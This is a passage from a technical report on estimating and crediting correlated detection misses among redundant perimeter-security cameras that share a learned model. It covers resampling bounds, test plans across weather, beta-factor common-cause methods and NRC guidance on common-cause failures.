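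The analyst can estimate the uncertainty by resampling. A program draws 200 rows at random from the table, returning each row before drawing the next, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the average correlation for the new table, then repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval, here from roughly 0.06 to 0.32. The program has to draw whole rows, because drawing each camera's results separately would pair results from different walks and remove the correlation being measured.

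Resampling works less well for the joint miss probability because so few walks get past all three cameras. About one resampled table in eight would contain no such walk. An exact binomial calculation for 2 in 200 gives an interval from 0.0012 to 0.036, so the true probability could be close to the 0.001 that independence predicts or 36 times that. The beta distribution gives a narrower range, from 0.003 to 0.021, for correlations of 0.06 to 0.32 with p fixed at 0.1. But this range depends on the assumed pattern of difficulty, and two joint misses are far too few to check that assumption.

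### When no walk gets past every camera

If the table contains no joint miss, neither will any resampled table, and the program will report an interval from 0 to 0. The analyst needs a different calculation. If the joint miss probability is J, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n walks is (1 − J)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest J that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

J = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

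| Walks with no joint miss | Highest joint miss probability not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 29 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 |

The number of walks in the first row matches the number of trials without a miss that Sandia National Laboratories lists for showing 90% detection by one sensor. A hundred walks without a joint miss still allow a joint miss probability of about 3%, thirty times what it would be if the cameras missed independently. Passing the test in the last row is harder than just completing 2,995 walks, because cameras with a joint miss probability of exactly 0.001 would get through that many without a joint miss only 5% of the time.

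Testing for independence gets harder as the claimed reliability rises. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. Camera systems seldom aim for such rates, but an analyst can reach them on paper by multiplying the cameras' individual miss rates. If five cameras each detect 90% of walkers and miss independently, the probability that all five miss the same walker is 0.00001. Supporting that figure would take about 300,000 test walks in which at least one camera detects the walker every time.

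### How consistent conditions hide correlation

A site could complete thousands of walks and still find no correlation if all of them took place in the same conditions. Let M₁ be 1 when camera 1 misses a walk and 0 when it detects it, define M₂ likewise for camera 2, and let θ₁(s) and θ₂(s) be their miss probabilities in scenario s. The law of total covariance divides the dependence into two parts:

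Cov(M₁, M₂) = E[Cov(M₁, M₂ | s)] + Cov(θ₁(s), θ₂(s))

The first part is the average dependence within a scenario. The second part comes from scenarios that are hard or easy for both cameras. If every walk has the same tester, weather and light, s does not vary, so the second part is zero even if the cameras have the same weaknesses.

In 200 walks, the three cameras in the earlier fog example would give these average results:

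| Nights chosen for the 200 walks | Each camera misses | Walks with two or more misses | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | 5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All foggy | 55% | 115 | 115 |
| 180 clear, 20 foggy | 10% | 12.8 | 5.6 |

Only the mixed test shows any correlation. Someone who tested only on clear nights would conclude that the cameras were independent and calculate the probability that all three miss an intrusion as 0.05³, or 0.000125. If a tenth of intrusions came in fog, the true probability would be 0.0168, about 134 times as high.

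Standard testing advice can mislead a site that wants to measure correlation. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories tell testers to "minimize variables", and their statements of confidence assume consistent conditions within a set of tests. This makes sense for one sensor, because the result then applies to a clearly defined situation. The slides also recommend testing in conditions likely to degrade performance, such as darkness and bad weather. One example, a radar test with 530 runs, lists weather as an uncontrolled variable. Uncontrolled weather is better than constant weather for measuring correlation, as long as someone records it for every run.

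Separate tests of each camera can reveal some of the correlation between their misses if testers record the conditions. For example, if both cameras miss more people in fog, testers can calculate how much fog contributes from each camera's miss rates on clear and foggy nights and the share of nights that are foggy. But this calculation leaves out any condition the testers did not record. If both cameras also miss more people in dark clothing and nobody recorded the clothing, the effect on joint misses will show up only in test walks that both cameras covered.

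### A test plan that varies the conditions

The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide, already calls for some facilities to check that operators can assess alarms by day, by night and in various weather. For facilities with the most sensitive nuclear material, it recommends performance tests at least twice a year. Two test days a year would cover few kinds of weather, even with many test walks on each day. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, the version that the draft would replace does not account for new technologies that require different kinds of testing.

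Whitehead and colleagues name vegetation, wildlife and weather among the things that affect outdoor sensors. No plan can include every combination, but a site might start with something like this:

| Condition | Variations | How to arrange them |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, low sun, night | Schedule sessions for each |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog or snow | Keep a team ready for bad weather |
| Tester | Six people of different builds, in varied clothing | All six take part in every session |
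| Movement | Two kinds from the site's own threat definition | Each tester does both in every session |

The plan covers nine combinations of light and weather, with two sessions for each and 12 walks per session, for a total of 216 walks. All six testers take part in every session so that trouble detecting one person isn't mistaken for trouble detecting people at night. The site should also keep the same software version throughout, since an update would require a new set of records.

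Spreading the walks over many sessions matters because walks on the same evening share many conditions. If the results of two walks in one session have a correlation of 0.2, n walks in sessions of m estimate an average about as precisely as n / (1 + 0.2(m − 1)) independent walks. The 216 walks would be equivalent to about 68 independent walks if split over 18 sessions, but only 19 if split over four. For the same reason, a resampling program should draw whole sessions when many walks share one, or its confidence intervals will be too narrow.

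A plan with this much bad weather will produce more joint misses than the site's normal mix of conditions, so the analyst has to weight the results. If half the walks in the fog example took place in fog, 8.3% of them would get past all three cameras, five times the true 1.68%. Weighting the foggy walks by 0.1 and the clear ones by 0.9 corrects this. The weighted estimate is also more precise than one from 180 clear walks and 20 foggy ones, with a standard error of about 0.004 instead of 0.008, because nearly all the joint misses happen in fog. Knight and Leveson did not need weights, because they drew their inputs at random and could assume the same failure probability for each test. Planned walks are not a random sample of intrusions, so the z-test can detect dependence only within the chosen mix.

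### Replaying recorded video

Staged walks are expensive and hard to schedule for fog. A site can also use the recordings it keeps for checking updates. If the video from all the cameras is synchronised, replaying a recorded walk through the model shows whether every camera detects or misses the person at the same time, and nobody has to repeat the walk.

But replaying the same 216 walks ten times still tests only 216 walks. If the supplier uses the recordings to tune the detector, good results on them also become less informative. Replay also misses live faults. An old recording doesn't show dirt that has since collected on the lens, and a replay on a separate computer may miss a wrong camera setting or a network that drops frames.

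It therefore makes sense to test for weaknesses in the model with replay and for everything else with a smaller number of live walks. The site can record each live walk and compare the alarms raised at the time with those from the replay. If 59 walks all match, the mismatch rate is below 5% at 95% confidence. A live fault could still blind every camera a few per cent of the time, which would matter far more than a joint miss probability of 0.001 from independent misses.

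### Too much agreement compared with what?

Even with complete records, analysts can disagree about whether the cameras miss together too often. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that any such claim depends on a baseline, a model of how much agreement to expect from independent systems. Suppose two AI models each answer 80% of a test's questions correctly. A baseline that assumes independence and uses only their accuracy predicts that they will agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 68% of the questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each has a 60% chance on the rest, they will agree on 76% even if their errors on the hard questions are independent. The extra eight percentage points are excess agreement under the first baseline, but not under one that accounts for difficulty.

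Jo and colleagues tested this on 72 language models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the answers. They then subtracted the predicted chance of a correct answer from each result, and any correlation left between models is the excess. When they assumed that all questions were equally difficult, most models' errors were positively correlated. Allowing difficulty to vary shrank the correlations sharply, and some that had been strongly positive became slightly negative. The same happened with 451 mostly open models on a harder test.

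The result also depended on which models Jo and colleagues compared. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When they analysed the random forests alone, they found almost no excess correlation, because the method counted every case that random forests tended to get wrong as hard in general. The correlation emerged only after they added other kinds of models. Excess agreement is therefore hardest to measure when all the available models are alike, as they would be at a site where every camera runs the same detector.

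A theorem in the paper shows that a baseline with enough hidden conditions can explain any pattern of agreement. For example, three cameras can produce eight patterns of alarms and misses. If an analyst treated each pattern as a separate scenario, the outcomes within each scenario would be fixed and no dependence would remain. Jo and colleagues still found two clusters among the 451 models that seemed to reflect who had developed the models rather than how accurate they were, and they took this as evidence of some real excess agreement. They recommend deciding in advance what the baseline may explain and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

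For path analysis, the choice of baseline matters less than this dispute suggests. In the mixed test of 180 clear and 20 foggy walks, two or more cameras miss 12.8 walks on average. A baseline that ignores fog predicts 5.6 and one that includes it predicts 12.8, so the excess is either 7.2 walks or zero. The chance that an intruder gets past all three cameras is 0.0168 whichever baseline is used. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about programs, that in operation it matters only that they fail on the same input, not why. An analyst who multiplies average miss probabilities therefore needs to use the joint probability over all conditions instead, with nothing subtracted for difficulty. Multiplying within each scenario and then averaging, as before, gives the same 0.0168.

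The baseline matters when a site is deciding what to change. Replacing the model on one camera might help in fog if only this model misses intruders there, but it will not help much if every detector does. The cameras' own records cannot distinguish these cases, but running the same video through other suppliers' detectors could. The effect of the choice of test conditions is harder to avoid, because it changes the joint figure itself. Two careful analysts who disagree about how many intrusions would happen in fog will get different answers from the same 216 walks.

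## Reducing shared failures and deciding how much credit redundant cameras deserve

If a site's cameras miss the same intrusions, changing its equipment can remove some of the shared causes. The site's analysts must then decide how much protection to credit to cameras that can still fail together. Both decisions depend on what the cameras share. A second supplier's detector does little when fog hides an intruder from every camera, and adding radar does little if the faulty filter that rejects the cameras' alarms also rejects the radar's.

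### What each design measure removes

| Measure | Shared cause it removes | Shared causes that remain | Nuisance alarms it adds | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, microwave or buried cable | Model, lens, lighting | Power, network, operators, severe weather | Moving vegetation, animals, running water | Separate tests, parts and skills |
| Thermal camera | Need for visible light | The model, if it also processes thermal pictures | Warm animals | Its own test recordings |
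| Second supplier's model | Weights, settings, updates | Overlapping training data, light, weather | Whatever only the second model mistakes for a person | Two sets of updates and test records |
| Conventional motion detector | Trained model and its data | Camera, view, light, weather | Often many outdoors | Calibration for each view |
| Alarm route around the filter | The filter's mistakes | Joint misses by the sensors, operators | Those the filter would have removed | Separate tests of the route |

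The earlier blind-spot example gives a rough idea of what these differences are worth. Three cameras with the same model each miss 10% of intrusions, and they all miss the same 5%. Unless the table says otherwise, each new sensor or model also misses 10%:

| Change | Every sensor misses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.050 |
| Add a fourth camera with the same model | 0.050 |
| Give camera 3 another supplier's model, which shares half of the blind spot | 0.027 |
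| Replace camera 3 with a radar that misses 30% of intrusions in the blind spot | 0.015 |
| Add a motion detector that misses 20% of intrusions, unrelated to the cameras' misses | 0.010 |
| Replace camera 3 with a radar whose misses are unrelated to the cameras' | 0.005 |

A radar that missed half of all intrusions would still be a better third sensor than another camera that detects 90% of them, if the radar's misses were unrelated to the cameras'. The probability that both cameras and the radar all missed an intrusion would be 0.026.

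In *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems*, a technical report for NRC licensees, Bowen, Sohinki and Potter (2017) recommend "complementary sensors with orthogonal detection criteria" where a camera cannot distinguish a person from the background. These sensors respond to unrelated properties of an intruder, though a storm can still impair several at once.

A second supplier's model removes fewer shared causes, partly because both suppliers may have worked from the same request. Bishop describes an experiment in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each programmed a simple reactor protection system. Comparing the programs revealed seven faults, all caused by gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Two of the faults appeared in more than one program. Similarly, if a site asks two suppliers for a model that detects people walking, both products may be poor at detecting anyone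 who moves differently. Bishop suggests that it may make more sense to use systems that work in different ways than to rely heavily on separately written software.

Even unrelated faults can cause joint misses. Suppose two detectors each use several cues, such as shape and movement, and raise an alarm if they recognise any one of them. In 90% of intrusions the other cues are sufficient, so a fault in recognising shapes makes no difference. In the remaining 10%, only the shape is available. If unrelated faults make each detector fail to recognise the shape half the time, each misses 5% of intrusions and both miss 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent. Bishop reports this effect, called error masking, in the reactor protection programs.

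Having two models makes testing easier. The site can run both on the same video and examine every disagreement, a method called back-to-back testing. When researchers tried this on the reactor protection programs, they found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments found only 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270, perhaps partly because they counted a fault as found only when a majority of programs outvoted the faulty one. The method can't reveal intrusions that both models miss.

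A conventional motion detector compares successive frames and groups the pixels that change. As Bowen and colleagues explain, it then checks the group's size, speed and direction against set rules. These rules need no training images, so a person of unfamiliar appearance can still trigger the detector. But blowing snow, driving rain, moving shadows and a shaking camera cause nuisance alarms. To calibrate each camera, someone may have to stand at three or four distances from it so that the software can account for people looking smaller when they are farther away.

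Sending some alarms around the filter protects against the filter's own mistakes. Bishop describes a comparable arrangement in Canada's CANDU reactors, where two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms and no voting is necessary. In the earlier example of three unlike sensors behind one filter, the system missed 2.1% of intrusions. If one sensor also sends its alarms straight to the operators, the system misses 0.3%, but the operators receive all of that sensor's nuisance alarms.

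The site could instead let alarms bypass the filter only when at least two sensors react. The site then misses an intrusion if all three sensors miss it, which happens 0.1% of the time, or if exactly one detects it and the filter rejects that alarm, which adds about 0.05%. Unrelated nuisance alarms seldom coincide, so this should disturb the operators less, although a storm could set off several sensors together. The second alarm must come early enough for the guards to respond.

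### When extra alarms cancel the benefit

When any one sensor can raise the alarm, nuisance alarms add up. If three sensors in a zone each produce one nuisance alarm a day, operators have about three a day to assess, although the NRC recommends no more than one.

Suppose the three cameras in the blind-spot example miss 5.0% of intrusions and the operators wrongly dismiss 1% of those the cameras detect. The site then misses about 6.0% of intrusions. Adding a radar whose misses are unrelated to the cameras' cuts the total to 1.5% if the operators still dismiss 1% of detected intrusions. If the radar's nuisance alarms lead them to dismiss 5.5%, the total returns to 6.0%. A site should therefore measure how well its operators assess alarms before and after it adds a sensor.

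### Four ways to credit the cameras

Whatever equipment the site chooses, the analyst still has to enter something for cameras that share a model. Take the three cameras that each miss 10% of intrusions, with the earlier test result of 2 joint misses in 200 walks. If an alarm from any of them reaches the guards in time, the choices give:

| Entry for the three cameras | Joint miss probability | P(I) |
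|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, for comparison | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| One sensor | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| Beta factor of 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.950 |
| Measured joint misses | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| Range from the same test | 0.0012–0.036 | 0.964–0.999 |

Counting the cameras as one sensor with a 10% miss rate requires no data on how often they miss together. If an alarm from any one camera is enough, this method cannot understate the probability that the group misses an intrusion, provided that the 10% figure is correct. It overstates that probability where a second camera catches much of what the first misses, and it gives a site no credit for adding a second view. It can understate the probability where the system requires alarms from two cameras out of three. If each camera missed 10% of intrusions and every miss involved exactly two cameras, the group would miss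 15%.

A beta factor gives redundant cameras partial credit, but the result depends almost entirely on the value chosen. A β of 0.1 might be reasonable for pumps but would be far too lenient for cameras with the 5% blind spot, which need 0.5. That value would be too harsh if the cameras' views differed enough to make joint misses rare. Beta factors are more useful for comparing designs, because the analyst can apply the same β wherever cameras share a model, then raise or lower it to see how the ranking changes.

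The measured figure has the advantage of coming from the cameras in question. It is too optimistic if the test walks left out fog or if the supplier has since changed the model, and too pessimistic if testers worked mostly in bad weather and the analyst did not reweight the results. It is also very uncertain because it is based on only two joint misses.

A range shows that uncertainty and may still be enough for a decision. If the site requires a P(I) of 0.95, both 0.964 and 0.999 pass. But the range also includes 0.995, the P(I) of the earlier path with two unlike sensors, so the test doesn't show whether this path is weaker. The cameras get too little credit if managers treat the lower end of the range as the best estimate. They get too much if the range covers only chance variation in the 200 walks and ignores untested conditions. Programs that rank thousands of paths need single numbers,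 so the analyst would have to run them once with each end of the range.

Without joint tests, counting the cameras as one sensor seems safest. After tests that cover the main conditions, the upper end of the measured interval, 0.036, is easier to defend than 0.1 or 0.010. Using it gives the cameras substantial credit without assuming that two joint misses is a typical result.

### The case for multiplying anyway

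Assuming that cameras miss independently is practical because it requires only each sensor's own score, so an analyst can compare many designs in an afternoon. It also keeps new results comparable with older ones, whereas two analysts who chose different beta factors could rank the same sites differently. Cameras with different views don't always miss together, so counting them as one sensor is also wrong.

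Multiplying the cameras' miss probabilities is quick, which is a good reason to do it in a first pass, but repeating the calculation with the cameras counted as one sensor takes only a few more minutes. Comparing designs is a weaker reason to multiply, because the comparison is fair only if the sensors in each design depend on each other to a similar degree. In the earlier comparison, a correlation of about 0.1 was enough to reverse the ranking of two paths. Analysts who need continuity with old reports can print the figure that assumes independence beside the corrected one. Different views justify some credit for the extra cameras, but multiplication gives them as much credit as if their misses were independent.

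Cautious scores for each camera compensate poorly for shared failures. Entering 80% detection instead of 90% raises the product of the miss probabilities from 0.001 to 0.008, still far below the 0.050 of the blind-spot example. To reach 0.050, an analyst would have to enter 63% for cameras that really detect 90%, which would badly understate detection on any path guarded by only one of them.

### One component in several groups

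Beta factors usually come from failure records, which hardly exist for new software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to assign beta factors without such records. It also deals with components that share one cause of failure with some neighbours and a different cause with others.

Shorthill and colleagues use a version of the beta-factor model by Kančev and Čepin that lets a component belong to several groups, each with its own β. The rest of the component's failure probability is independent:

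independent share = 1 − (β₁ + β₂ + …)

To find each β, an analyst grades the group on eight qualities, including variety in the software, similarity of inputs, testing and safety culture. Each grade has a fixed number of points, with more points for a weaker defence. β is the total divided by 100,000, and it always falls between 0.001 and 0.999. Similarity of inputs and lack of software variety together account for almost half of the maximum total.

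Shorthill and colleagues apply this to a reactor trip system with eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions. All eight run the same software, but each division has its own sensors:

| Points | All eight processors | The two in one division |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of software variety | 23,976 | 23,976 |
| Similarity of inputs | 10,112 | 23,976 |
| Six other qualities | 8,830 | 8,830 |
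| β | 0.429 | 0.568 |

Together the two betas leave only 0.3% of a processor's software failures independent. This fits the expectation that identical software will mostly fail together, but it doesn't test the method, because the researchers chose the points with that expectation in mind. The scoring is also sensitive to individual grades. The paper's guide seems to call for a lower grade for the inputs of the eight processors, which would reduce 0.429 to 0.371.

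The crucial judgement for three cameras with one model is whether their views of the same intruder count as three inputs or one. If the other grades stay as they were for the processors, three inputs give a β of 0.33 and a joint miss probability of 0.033, while one input gives 0.57 and 0.057. The analyst must state this judgement openly under the method, but only joint tests can show which answer is closer.

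Overlapping groups are easier to justify. Suppose cameras 1 and 2 share a model, while cameras 2 and 3 share a network switch. Each misses 10% of intrusions, with a β of 0.4 for the model and 0.05 for the switch:

| Camera | Misses from the model | Misses from the switch | Independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | none | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| 3 | none | 0.005 | 0.095 |

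All three cameras then miss with probability 0.0046. Most of this comes from intrusions that the shared model misses and that camera 3 also happens to miss. Putting all three cameras in one group with a β of 0.4 would give 0.040, almost nine times too high, while treating them as independent would give 0.001, which is too low.

The switch should count as a shared cause of missed detections only for faults that nobody notices. To test whether a fault would be noticed, Bowen and colleagues recommend cutting the switch's power and checking that every connected camera reports a loss of video.

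The method applies only to identical components with equal failure probabilities, so it does not strictly fit a mixed perimeter where a camera and a radar share a switch. An analyst could instead enter the switch failure as a separate event with its own probability. If a component belongs to many groups, its betas can also add up to more than 1, and the analyst then has to scale them down.

### Averaging a shared failure or removing the equipment

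In *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, Sandia researchers Gordon and Wyss (2005) compared two ways to handle shared computer technology. They considered an imaginary facility with a fence, a portal and a vault, where computer networks control some of the sensors and barriers. They used EASI to calculate how well the facility would stop an intruder if someone had attacked those networks.

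Their expected-value method multiplies the performance of each affected sensor or barrier by the chance that its network withstands the attack, then runs EASI once. In one example, a network has a 0.497 chance of withstanding attack and controls two sensors that normally detect 70% and 50% of intruders, so the method enters about 35% and 25%. If the sensors' misses were independent, at least one sensor would detect 51% of intruders at these reduced rates. But both sensors depend on the same network. Together they detect 85% of intruders if it holds and none if it fails, so the correct figure is 0.497 × 0.85, or 42%. The error comes from averaging each sensor's performance over both outcomes before combining the sensors, as happens when cameras' detection rates are averaged over clear and foggy nights.

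The bounding method removes all the equipment that a network controls, runs EASI on what remains, and then factors in the probability that the network withstands an attack. Gordon and Wyss preferred it because it shows how much the facility depends on each piece of equipment and whether attacking the network would help an intruder. They found that the expected-value method sometimes gave higher results than the bounding method and sometimes lower, and advised against mixing the two when comparing facilities.

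Their study concerns deliberate attacks on networks, so applying it to a detector's accidental weaknesses requires a change. The bounding formula counts a failed network attack as a success for the defence, whereas an intruder outside a detector's blind spot still has an ordinary chance of getting through. If a share w of intrusions falls in the blind spot, then

P(I) = w × P(I without the cameras) + (1 − w) × P(I with the cameras working normally)

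Suppose the path also has a fence sensor that detects half of all intrusions, independently of the cameras. With a 5% blind spot, P(I) is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9999, or 0.975. The analyst's report should also include the 0.5, because it is P(I) when the shared model fails and, unlike the 0.975, doesn't depend on a guess about how often that happens.

### What regulators require of reactor controls

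Nuclear reactor regulators already consider what would still work if shared software failed. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for staff who review digital reactor controls, warns that redundant parts of a system may fail together if they run identical copies of software. It says that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are, but reviewers can still examine their consequences.

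The NRC relaxed its policy in 2023 by allowing applicants to justify their designs with risk estimates. Under the revised policy, described in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), an applicant must show that each postulated common-cause failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it is not risk significant. If the failure is risk significant and other measures are inadequate, the applicant must provide a different means of doing the job, such as another system or manual controls, and document why the same cause is unlikely to disable it.

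Reviewers can disregard a possible failure if the system is diverse enough. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts must not share power supplies, memory, communications or maintenance tools whose failure could disable them all. Two camera models on one server would have trouble meeting that standard, even if they came from different suppliers.

Applicants can also rely on testing, but only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. That may be feasible for a simple logic device. It is impossible for a learned video detector, because the number of possible 100-by-100-pixel images with 256 shades of grey already has more than 24,000 digits.

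Under U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance, an applicant may assume that a common-cause failure has a probability of 1 and calculate how much it raises the risk of a reactor accident. A lower probability is acceptable if it is conservative and has a technical basis. The failure is not risk significant if it adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage and less than one in ten million to the yearly chance of a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC cautions that one published method for scoring a system's diversity has never been benchmarked and should not be the sole basis for accepting a design.

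Assuming that the shared model always fails would give the three cameras less credit than any of the four crediting choices. Their P(I) would be zero, compared with 0.9 if they counted as one sensor. With two cameras and an unrelated 90% radar, P(I) would be 0.9. The calculation shows which paths depend on a single model, but it does not estimate how often intruders get through.

These requirements apply to reactor controls, not perimeter cameras. For security systems, Bowen and colleagues tell licensees to test video software thoroughly in its intended setting before they commit to it, which would reveal a poor detector more readily than a shared weakness. A federal rule on the security of radioactive material, reproduced by FindLaw, requires sites to prepare for one shared cause of failure, the loss of primary power. For detection itself, the rule allows any one of several means, including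 a monitored video system. The NRC's draft guide on perimeter alarms cites two restricted documents on the threats that sites must be able to withstand, so outsiders cannot fully check what the NRC expects of detection software.
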